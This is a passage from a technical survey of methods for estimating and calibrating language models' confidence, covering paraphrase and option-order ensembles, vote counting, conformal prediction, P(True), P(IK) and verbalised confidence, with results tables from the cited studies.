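max over a of [(1/n) × Σ P(a | prompt i)] ≤ (1/n) × Σ [max over a of P(a | prompt i)]

Pooled confidence equals the average confidence of the individual prompts when they all favour the same answer. For example, if two prompts give answer A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the pooled probability is 0.8. Pooling therefore lowers confidence below that average only when the prompts disagree about the best answer.

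When pooling answers across prompts lowers a model's average confidence, calibration improves only if the model was overconfident. Suppose a model has an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.70. If pooling lowers confidence to 0.75 without changing accuracy, the gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.05. If accuracy had been 0.85, the same drop would have opened a gap of 0.10. If the model was already underconfident, the drop would widen the existing gap, and any gain in accuracy from pooling would widen it further.

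On the Brier score, by contrast, pooling always does at least as well as the separate prompts do on average. This is because, for any fixed option, the average squared error of the separate probabilities equals the squared error of the pooled probability plus the variance across prompts. If A is the right answer in the example, the separate squared errors are 0.01 and 0.36, which average 0.185. The pooled squared error is 0.1225, and the variance is 0.0625. Pooling can still do worse than the best prompt, which may be the original wording.

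In *Calibrating Black Box LLMs with Prompt Variations*, Hua, Svegliato and colleagues tested averaging on text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback. The model reworded each question itself. They also tried temperature scaling, which flattens or sharpens the final probabilities using a single constant. The results below cover 900 questions, 100 from each of nine datasets.

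| Method | ECE | Brier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question only | 0.141 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Average over rewordings | 0.116 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.090 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.039 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Averaging alone reduced ECE less than temperature scaling alone, which needs only one prompt, but combining the two gave by far the lowest ECE. On questions about marketing, where the model was nearly calibrated from the start, averaging raised the ECE from 0.037 to 0.047 but improved the Brier score from 0.13 to 0.12. With only 100 questions, the rise in ECE could easily be chance, though it is also what one would expect when there is little overconfidence to remove.

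The rewordings also lowered accuracy, most of all on nutrition questions, where it fell from 0.72 to 0.65. A paraphrase can lose a detail or change the meaning, so that the model answers a slightly different question. In *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues similarly found that pooling answers from reworded factual prompts improved calibration but lowered the accuracy of some models. They say the main difficulty is writing good variants.

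Hua and colleagues call their method black-box because it does not touch the model's weights. It does need token probabilities, however.

### Reordering the options

Averaging a model's answers over different option orders is meant to correct for its preference for a particular position. Suppose a model knows nothing about a two-option question and always gives a probability of 0.7 to whichever option comes first. If Paris is listed first, Paris gets 0.7 and Lyon gets 0.3. If Lyon is listed first, the numbers swap. Each city averages 0.5 over the two orders, which is the right confidence for a guess between two options.

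Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, but four of those orders are enough to cancel this kind of bias. Rotating the list puts each option in each position once. If the model gives the positions fixed probabilities q₁ to q₄, each option's average probability is (q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄)/4, or 0.25.

Averaging the probabilities from the two orders cancels the position bias only approximately when the model would favour one answer without that bias. Suppose the right answer would have odds of 2 to 1 without the bias, and being listed first multiplies an option's odds by 3. The right answer then has odds of 6 to 1 (a probability of 0.857) when it comes first and 2 to 3 (0.4) when it comes second. These probabilities average 0.629, a little below the 0.667 it would have without the bias. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead recovers the 2 to 1 odds exactly, because multiplying by 3 in one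 order cancels dividing by 3 in the other.

A preference for the content of an option, such as a common myth, survives any reordering and may well survive paraphrasing too.

### Counting votes across prompts

If a model returns only text, an operator can ask each version of the question once and count the answers. The option with the most votes may not have the highest average probability. For example, if three prompts give option A probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10 in a two-option question, A gets two of the three votes, but its average probability is 0.40.

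In *Strength in Numbers*, Portillo Wightman, Delucia and Dredze (2023) tested agreement between prompts as a confidence estimate for three models, T0, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3, on ten multiple-choice datasets. This agreement was better calibrated than the log probability of the answer to a single prompt. With five prompts, a vote share can change only in steps of 0.2, so they added prompts written by a language model to those written by people, which gave finer estimates.

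They compare using many prompts with taking one probability from one prompt. This doesn't show whether an operator who can collect twelve replies should use twelve different prompts or repeat the same one.

### Spreading a fixed number of samples

Cox and colleagues addressed that question by keeping the number of samples constant and varying only how many paraphrases they came from. One of their examples pairs "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" with "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" A model that responds to the meaning should give the same distribution of answers to both. They treat any difference as a form of overfitting, in which the model has learned particular strings of words better than the question those words express.

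Their analysis splits the variance of the answers into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each prompt + variance between the prompts' averages

The two earlier prompts, which gave answer A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, illustrate the split. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the variances within the prompts are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which average 0.165. The variance between 0.9 and 0.4 is 0.0625. The total is 0.2275, so wording accounts for just over a quarter of it.

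For free-text answers, Cox and colleagues represent each answer as a vector, a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. They then add up the variance across dimensions. This measure allows for partial similarity, whereas semantic entropy requires a yes-or-no judgment about whether two answers mean the same thing.

They call the uncertainty between prompts epistemic, the usual term for uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, and the uncertainty within prompts aleatoric, the term for randomness that more knowledge would not remove. These labels fit loosely, because a model that guesses at random when asked for someone's year of birth will give widely varying answers to a single wording, even though the cause is a lack of knowledge.

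The split also explains why more paraphrases should help. If the aim is to estimate how often the model gives an answer across all wordings, and the paraphrases are a random selection of them, then

variance of the estimate = between-prompt variance / number of paraphrases + within-prompt variance / total number of samples

With the numbers above, six samples from one wording give a standard error of √(0.0625 + 0.165/6), or 0.30, compared with about 0.19 for one sample from each of six wordings. Extra samples from a single wording cannot bring the standard error below 0.25, because they do not reduce the first term.

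The experiments used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions. The table gives the AUROC of the total variance for GPT-3.5, averaged over five runs. (The paper multiplies these by 100, so its 79.0 is 0.790 here.)

| Paraphrases × samples from each | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 6 | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 2 × 3 | 0.829 | 0.682 |
| 3 × 2 | 0.843 | 0.689 |
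| 6 × 1 | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 2 × 6 | 0.850 | 0.702 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.864 | 0.708 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

On TriviaQA, spreading six samples over six paraphrases raised the AUROC from 0.790 to 0.849, a larger gain than came from doubling the number of samples from one wording. On Natural Questions, the two changes had about the same effect. Using six paraphrases also raised the AUROC of semantic entropy on TriviaQA, from 0.756 to 0.803, so the benefit is not specific to the paper's own measure.

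Cox and colleagues also tried adding irrelevant tokens to the question, changing the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and varying the sampling temperature. Paraphrasing improved the AUROC most, without lowering accuracy. Varying the temperature also improved the AUROC but lowered accuracy.

They then compared two 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, the base model and a chat version trained with human feedback. They sampled twelve answers from each, using either one paraphrase of the question or six.

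| Model and dataset | One paraphrase | Six paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Base, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Chat, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Base, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Chat, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |

The base model hardly gained, and its improvement on TriviaQA was no larger than the variation between runs. The chat model gained four to five points, although with six paraphrases it still ranked its answers worse than the base model did with one. Cox and colleagues suggest that post-training makes a model depend more on the exact wording. This would fit the fixed model described earlier, which repeats one answer in every sample. If such a model's wrong answers change with the wording, paraphrasing reveals uncertainty that repeated sampling cannot.

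They also report the between-prompt share of the variance directly, and it was higher for the chat model in every comparison. On TriviaQA with two paraphrases, it was 38.0% for the chat model and 34.0% for the base model. This is weaker evidence than the AUROC results because their formula adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which sets the share to 50% for any question on which all the answers are identical. A model that repeats itself more often can therefore look more sensitive to wording than it is.

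The paper's AUROC figures measure only discrimination, although it describes its results as calibration. The figures come from 2023-generation models, and the comparison between base and chat models uses only one pair.

### Weighting the prompts

A plain average gives a clumsy prompt as much influence as a good one. *Bayesian prompt ensembles* describes a method, BayesPE, that learns a weight for each prompt:

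P(a) = Σ wᵢ × P(a | prompt i), where the weights wᵢ add up to 1

If one prompt gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.4, weighting them 0.8 and 0.2 produces a combined probability of 0.80, compared with 0.65 under equal weights. BayesPE estimates the weights from a small set of labelled examples using variational inference, a standard method for approximating which values the data support. It was significantly better calibrated than several alternatives on a range of text classification tasks.

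The prompts in BayesPE are different wordings of the task instruction, such as "Decide whether this review is positive". The same instructions apply to every input, so BayesPE can learn a weight for each one from its record of success and failure. It could not learn weights this way for paraphrases of a single question, because they have no such record.

Using fixed weights also assumes that the same prompts work best on every input. *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025) found that this assumption can fail when models judge AI-generated pictures. Standard prompt ensembles did not carry over well from text to this task. Grouping the images by appearance and letting the weights depend on the group improved accuracy and calibration.

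*Textual Bayes* (2025) treats the text of the prompt as the unknown quantity. A language model proposes changes to the prompt, and a version of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm accepts or rejects each one at random, favouring prompts better supported by the data and prior beliefs. This produces a collection of plausible prompts to use instead of a list fixed in advance.

### Rephrased instructions for robots

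In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) applied prompt ensembles to models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Here confidence means the estimated chance that the robot will complete its task. They computed it before the first movement, as the average probability of the tokens that encode the chosen action.

GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 rephrasings of each instruction, and the final estimate was the average confidence across them. The robot still acted on the original instruction. In simulation, with 500 trials per task set, averaging reduced the calibration error of one model, OpenVLA, by up to about 40%. Across six combinations of model and task set, the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score each fell in five and rose slightly for the model MolmoAct.

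The pooling inequality does not explain these gains. Zollo and Zemel let the model choose an action for each rephrasing and then average the probabilities of the chosen actions, so disagreement between the choices does not lower the result. Zollo and Zemel attribute the improvement to averaging out noise from word choice. Another possibility is that the models, which were trained further on these sets of tasks, are less confident about unfamiliar phrasings, which would correct some overconfidence.

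### Answer sets that hold up under rewording

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A simple version for multiple-choice questions works as follows.

1. Take calibration questions with known answers, and score each right answer as 1 minus the probability that the model gave it.
2. Find the cut-off that about 90% of these scores do not exceed.
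3. For a new question, keep every option whose score is at or below the cut-off.

With a cut-off of 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. The 90% rate holds on average even if the probabilities are poor, but the sets are then larger and less useful. The guarantee requires the new questions to resemble the calibration questions, and rewording can make them differ.

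In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) try to make the prediction sets more stable. For each paraphrase of a question, they pass the language model's hidden state, the numbers it computes internally, to a small network trained on labelled questions. This network outputs a probability for each option, and they average the resulting scores over the paraphrases. The main version therefore needs training data and access to the model's internals.

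An experiment with Qwen3-8B separated the effect of averaging from that of the trained network, using five datasets with six options per question. The test questions were reworded but the calibration questions were not. The last column gives the average number of options that enter or leave the set when the wording changes.

| Source of the probabilities | Wordings averaged | Right answer in set | Set size | Options changed |
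|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 1 | 91.4% | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Language model | 6 | 86.1% | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| Trained network | 1 | 90.0% | 1.36 | 0.20 |
| Trained network | 6 | 89.8% | 1.33 | 0.17 |

Most of the improvement comes from the trained network, which more than halved the size of the sets using a single wording. Averaging then made them slightly smaller and more stable. Averaging the language model's own probabilities also shrank the sets, but it made them miss the 90% target and change more when the wording changed.

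The mismatch between calibration and test questions seems to have caused the missed target. When Xin and colleagues reworded both, sets based on the same model's averaged probabilities contained the right answer 89.7% to 91.1% of the time. Anyone who uses a prompt ensemble with a cut-off learned from past questions should therefore reword those questions the same way as the new ones.

### Varied prompts against sampled chains

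In 2022, Wang and colleagues compared only the accuracy of prompt ensembles and self-consistency. On GSM8K, self-consistency with 40 sampled chains raised the accuracy of LaMDA (137 billion parameters) from 17.1% to 27.7%. Voting over three sets of handwritten examples reached only 18.6%, and voting over 40 random orders of the same examples reached 19.2%. The gap was smaller on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, where self-consistency reached 59.8% and voting over 40 orders reached 57.0%.

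The prompt ensembles in this test used greedy decoding, so each prompt contributed only its single most probable chain. Cox and colleagues sampled at random in every condition and added paraphrasing, so their results don't conflict with these. Sampled chains were more accurate, but their vote shares were not necessarily better calibrated.

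## Reading the probability a model gives to its own answer being true

Sampling and rewording estimate confidence from how much a model's answers vary, while the third family of methods has the model assess an answer directly. In most of their 2022 experiments, Kadavath and colleagues read the probabilities that a model assigned to particular next tokens, such as the label for "True", although later work often cites them for asking models how confident they are.

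Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to answer the question "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with a written percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They hoped that a few solved examples in the prompt would then help on unfamiliar tasks. They saw no major gains in early experiments, so they switched to an output head, a small added component that produces a number instead of text.

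Their main subjects were four base models built by Anthropic, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters.

### Lettered options and "none of the above"

The first experiments used multiple-choice questions. Each prompt listed the options as (A), (B), (C) and so on, then ended with "Answer:". The model's next-token probabilities gave a probability for each option.

On BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, the bigger models were better calibrated, and putting five solved examples in the prompt helped further. The largest models were also well calibrated on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that they found difficult. Accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated across the BIG Bench tasks. Calibration was worse when the options had no letters and the model had to write out its choice in full.

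A model can pick from a list just by comparing the options. To test whether models could also judge each option on its own, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last one with "none of the above". On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, accuracy dropped sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model seemed biased against the new option, and neither five nor twenty solved examples fixed this. A confident choice from a list is therefore weak evidence that the list contains the right answer.

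They next took the right answer to each question and one random wrong answer, and asked separately whether each was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated here too, except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. But people had written these answers, so this did not yet test the model on its own answers.

### P(True) on the model's own answers

To compute P(True), one samples an answer from the model, puts it into a second prompt and reads the probability of the label for "True". In outline, the second prompt looks like this:

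```
Question: Which planet has the shortest year?
Proposed answer: Venus
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The right answer is Mercury, so a good model should put most of its probability on (B). If it gives (A) a probability of 0.2, then P(True) is 0.2.

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on trivia questions, arithmetic, GSM8K, LAMBADA (which asks for a missing word in a passage) and HumanEval (which asks for short Python programs). Their basic prompt contained six handwritten examples, none from the dataset under test. With this prompt, P(True) noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated. Typical scores were close to 0.5, and almost every arithmetic answer scored above 0.5, whether right or wrong.

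Twenty examples from the same dataset made P(True) reasonably well calibrated but improved AUROC much less. This may be because the examples show how often answers of this kind are right, which helps set the scale of the scores but gives little information about any single answer. Getting this improvement requires questions with known answers from the task at hand.

Another version of the prompt listed five of the model's own sampled answers before the question about one of them. In the example above, the extra line might read "Mercury, Venus, Mercury, Mercury, Mars". This improved the results significantly on trivia, arithmetic and LAMBADA, but less on GSM8K and HumanEval, where the answers are long. The list shows how far the samples agree, so part of the benefit may come from the same information that self-consistency uses. Agreement is harder to see in long answers, since two correct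 programs can look different. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models often wrote a varied set of correct programs for the same HumanEval problem, which made the entropy of the samples a less useful signal as models grew.

Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that checking improves faster than answering. When they had models judge each other's answers, larger models judged more accurately, and smaller models' answers were easier to judge for models of every size. A model's own answers are hard for it to judge because it has already given them enough probability to generate them.

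### P(IK), a prediction made before answering

The model predicts P(IK), the probability that "I know", from the question alone, whereas P(True) requires an answer to assess. Kadavath and colleagues produced P(IK) as follows.

1. Sample 30 answers to each training question at temperature 1.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Add one training example per answer, pairing the question with the label "know" or "don't know".
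4. Train the output head, along with the rest of the model, to predict the label.

If 20 of the 30 answers are right, the loss on that question is

loss = −[20 ln p + 10 ln(1 − p)]

where p is the predicted probability. The loss is lowest at p = 20/30, so the training target is the fraction of sampled answers that are right. This fraction can include luck. In an example that Owain Evans suggested to the team, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four by choosing at random. P(IK) also gives every answer to a question the same score, so it can flag a doubtful question but cannot choose between two conflicting answers.

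The table shows how the largest model did after training on TriviaQA alone, and after wider training on all the listed tasks except GSM8K.

| Tested on | AUROC, TriviaQA only | AUROC, wider training | Brier, TriviaQA only | Brier, wider training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
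| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

In the wider-training columns, only the GSM8K row tests transfer to a new task, and there wider training raised the AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752. The increase on LAMBADA from 0.606 to 0.853 came from training on LAMBADA itself.

Ranking transferred to new tasks better than calibration did. After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score there was 0.194, compared with 0.042 when training included arithmetic. On LAMBADA it gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 that results from always predicting 0.5. On GSM8K it was mostly underconfident after trivia-only training but overconfident after wider training. An operator therefore cannot assume that P(IK) will be underconfident on a new task.

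P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the training questions came without any. For an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the score was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame raised it to 78%. On GSM8K, the score rose as the prompt revealed more of a correct solution. Flawed solutions also raised it, but by less, and hints copied from unrelated problems lowered it.

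### Self-knowledge or general difficulty

A high P(IK) may mean only that the question is easy for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different training text. They then looked at the trivia questions that only one model got right, 650 for A and 826 for B.

| Which model was right | Average P(IK) from A | Average P(IK) from B |
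|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model's scores were only about six percentage points higher on the questions it could answer, even though the two models differed completely on these questions. In a second test, both models were trained to predict A's successes, and then both to predict B's. Model B predicted A's successes as well as A did (both had an AUROC of 0.863), while A was somewhat worse than B at predicting B's (0.846 against 0.872). Most of the signal therefore seems to reflect how difficult a question is in general, with a small part specific to the model.

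*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tested ways to predict whether a model would fail to produce a target word before it tried. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, and a score based on token probabilities both did better than chance. The models' written ratings did not do so reliably. The average failure rate of the other five models on the same item predicted failure better than any of the probes. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a similar pattern for behaviour such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Frontier models' predictions about themselves fitted smaller models about as well as they fitted the frontier models.

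A score that tracks general difficulty is still useful for deciding which questions need a human check. It is less useful for finding gaps specific to one model, such as a fact that is missing from its training text but present in that of most other models.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran a similar test without a trained head. They asked models to state their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off because a reasoning model could solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, although most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance.

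The 2022 result that larger models predict their own success better did not carry over well to these stated estimates. Newer and larger models were generally no better at ranking tasks by their chance of success, although the Claude models improved from one generation to the next. Barkan and colleagues also tracked ten models through longer software tasks, and only four ranked their chances significantly better after submitting their work than after the first step.

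### What human-feedback training does to the probabilities

Kadavath and colleagues ran one quick experiment on models trained further with human feedback. These models' answer probabilities looked badly calibrated, which the team expected because training for reward narrows a model's predictions. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

At that setting, probabilities of 0.97 for one option and 0.01 for each of three others become about 0.68 and 0.11. The most probable option stays the same and only the model's confidence changes. In the 2022 work, one temperature worked for all three evaluations, which suggests that the training had sharpened the probabilities fairly uniformly. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that no single temperature could correct.

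OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the best-known plots of this effect, two charts that compare GPT-4's probabilities for the options A to D with its accuracy on part of MMLU. The points lie close to the line of perfect calibration before post-training but not after it, and the caption states that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". Some calibration remained in some settings of that period. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.96 on questions for the US medical licensing exam, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

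*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated the before-and-after comparison on six newer models with public weights. The table gives the ECE on MMLU for each model's base version and for its instruction-tuned version in the usual chat format.

| Model | Option letters, base | Option letters, tuned | P(True), base | P(True), tuned |
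|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.191 | 0.233 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.027 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.242 | 0.164 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.133 | 0.194 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.021 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 | 0.043 | 0.318 |

The 2022 finding therefore holds for option letters in base models, but not in the tuned versions that people normally use. Tuning worsened calibration in all twelve comparisons. The tuned Gemma 3 4B got 58% of the questions right, so its ECE of 0.42 is about what we would expect if it put nearly all its probability on one letter every time.

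The chat format accounts for only a small part of the increase in calibration error after tuning. For option letters, the average ECE was 0.062 in the base models, 0.193 in the tuned models without the chat format and 0.220 with it.

A base model can have a low ECE for P(True) and still be barely able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options of each question, so a quarter of the proposed answers were true. A model that always gave a probability of 0.25 would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.1875. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.021 but a Brier score of 0.1882, so it had almost no ability to tell right options from wrong ones. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a similar ECE but a Brier score of 0.099, which reflects good discrimination.

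After post-training, a model's option probabilities still carry information about whether its answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) ran four post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning and adjusted their option probabilities with a temperature fitted on separate questions. On two multiple-choice datasets, these probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the models' own confidence ratings.

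### Judging one's own answers in a chat

Kadavath and colleagues noted that their models had no explicit way to tell their own text from someone else's. Chat models do, because the chat format marks who wrote each message. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer once as the model's own message and once as part of the user's. The average P(True) was 0.158 higher and the ECE was 0.098 worse when the answer appeared as the model's own. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 0.076 and 0.077.

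In the main experiment, the researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, so most of the answers presented as the model's own were ones it would not have chosen. The effect there comes from where the answer appears in the conversation. It also occurred on tasks without listed options, including GSM8K, where the average gap in P(True) was 0.195. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend pasting the model's answer into a user message before asking for P(True). This reduces the overconfidence but does not make every model as well calibrated as its base version.

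P(True) also often does worse than counting votes at ranking answers. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) compared several methods on TableBench, a set of hard questions about tables. Three of the models have results for both P(True) and self-consistency with five samples.

| Model | P(True), AUROC | Vote share, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.624 | 0.854 |
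| GPT-4o-mini | 0.699 | 0.828 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.423 | 0.814 |

Gemini's score is below 0.5, so its wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than its right ones. GPT-4o did best on P(True), at 0.768. Voss describes P(True) as a "self-assessed probability" that the model gives in a second turn, which could be a token probability or a written number. The results are therefore stronger evidence about self-assessment in general than about the 2022 method.

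P(True) looks better when compared with weaker methods. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) tested models that answer questions about sound recordings, and found that P(True) and semantic entropy generally ranked answers better than scores based on the probability of the answer text. On trustworthiness benchmarks, the methods' ranking was less consistent. These results are consistent with those on tables, where the other methods compared several answers.

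### Stronger models and their own mistakes

In 2022, the benefit of keeping only answers with a P(True) above 0.5 grew with model size. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured a similar benefit across 37 models and nine datasets. Their models reasoned first and then gave a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", so the test involves no token probabilities. They define

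verifier gain = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all answers

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and, when checking its own answers, accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.16), or 77%, of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 points. If it instead accepts 80% of the wrong answers, the gain falls to about 3 points.

Self-checking gave the smallest gains, and checking by a model from a different family gave the largest. Among the post-trained models, those that solved more problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. For the strongest families tested, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, self-checking added almost nothing. The growing advantage that Kadavath and colleagues saw in base models does not extend to these reasoning models.

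Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A model that misses a mistake in its first check is likely to miss it again in a second.

A model that accepts many of its own wrong answers may be lenient with all answers, not just its own. *Verification Mirage* (2026) controlled for this in six models that answer questions about medical images, by comparing how readily each accepted its own errors and those of the other models. All six were more likely to accept their own. Phi-4-Multimodal's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.4 times higher when the answer was its own, and MedGemma-1.5-4B's were 8.5 times higher.

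The 2022 finding that weaker models' mistakes are easier to catch has held up well. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked solutions to difficult mathematics problems. All three found errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions.

### Probabilities after a reasoning chain

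Methods that read token probabilities have a further problem with reasoning models. If a chain of reasoning concludes that the answer is C, the probability of the letter C in the final answer will be close to 1, but this mostly measures whether the model will copy its own conclusion. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this bias as a methodological conflict that arose in a planned comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence. P(True) would have the same problem if a model wrote out its assessment before choosing between "True" and "False".

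*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in models that answer questions about images, reasoning worsened the calibration of the answer's probability in most settings. For one model on visual mathematics problems, the ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. Reasoning improved the calibration of agreement between sampled answers in all 16 combinations of model and dataset that allowed a comparison. The answer's probability had the lowest ECE in 13 of the 16 without reasoning, whereas agreement did with reasoning.

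A distinction similar to the one between P(IK) and P(True) applies to these models. *CALIBER* (2026) treats a model's confidence before reasoning as an estimate of how likely it is to solve the problem, and its confidence afterwards as an estimate of how likely the answer it reached is to be right. The two should differ when, for instance, a model usually fails on a type of problem but has found a sound solution this time.

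A trained readout similar to the 2022 output head can avoid relying on the final token. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a simple probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict correctness from a model's internal state after the reasoning chain, just before the answer. On Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, the probe was substantially better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. The test used four sets of factual questions, including TriviaQA, so it involved a much smaller change from the training data than the 2022 move from trivia to passage completion, where P(IK) was poorly calibrated.

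## Asking the model to state its confidence

Verbalised confidence is the simplest of these methods to use. The prompt asks for an answer and the probability that it is right, and the model writes something like "Paris, 90%". The model generates the 90% token by token, just as it generated "Paris", with no separate component to calculate it.

Suppose that, when stating its confidence in an answer, a model gives "90" a probability of 0.5 as the next token, "95" a probability of 0.3 and "80" a probability of 0.2. With greedy decoding, the model always states 90%, but with sampling it states 95% in about three replies out of ten. Numbers from separate replies may also contradict each other. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) describes a model that gives one answer 100% confidence in one sample and a different answer 95% in another.

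Training text influences the confidence a model states. People often give round, high figures, and a model can copy that habit regardless of how likely its answer is to be correct. The number may also depend on internal signals about how reliable the answer is. A stated 90% looks the same in either case, so researchers have to compare many stated confidences with how often the answers are correct.

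### Training GPT-3 to state a number

The method goes back to *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, in which Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They chose arithmetic because GPT-3's abilities there differ greatly from people's, so copying human expressions of doubt would not produce good calibration.

1. Divide the arithmetic tasks into sub-tasks by operation, number of digits and number format.
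2. Have GPT-3 answer 100 questions from each sub-task and record its accuracy.
3. Label every answer in the sub-task with that accuracy, whether the answer is right or wrong.
4. Train GPT-3 further on about 10,000 of these questions, answers and labels.

If GPT-3 answered 19% of a sub-task's questions correctly, every answer in that sub-task was labelled "19%". These labels are crude. Lin and colleagues note, for example, that "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low label because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

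The training questions mainly involved addition and subtraction, and the median accuracy on them was 21%. One test used multiplication and division. The other used questions with many right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, on which the median accuracy was 65%. The table gives the Brier score and the calibration error (an ECE with equal-sized bins) for each.

| Source of the confidence | Many answers, Brier | Many answers, error | Multiply and divide, Brier | Multiply and divide, error |
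|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, trained | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of the answer text | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True", trained | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| One fixed number for every answer | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

Stated numbers did best by far on questions with many right answers. They did worst on multiplication and division, where a single fixed number would have done slightly better. Lin and colleagues conclude that they carry over "reasonably well" to both tests, which is generous for multiplication and division. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the trained model has Brier scores of 0.290 and 0.127, so small differences between the rows mean little.

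That comparison also tested whether the model had merely learned that large numbers are hard. A regression on surface features, such as the operator and the number of digits, scored 0.297 and 0.177 and did clearly worse on multiplication and division. Putting 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as the full training. Lin and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that GPT-3 already had internal features related to correctness and only needed to learn to report them.

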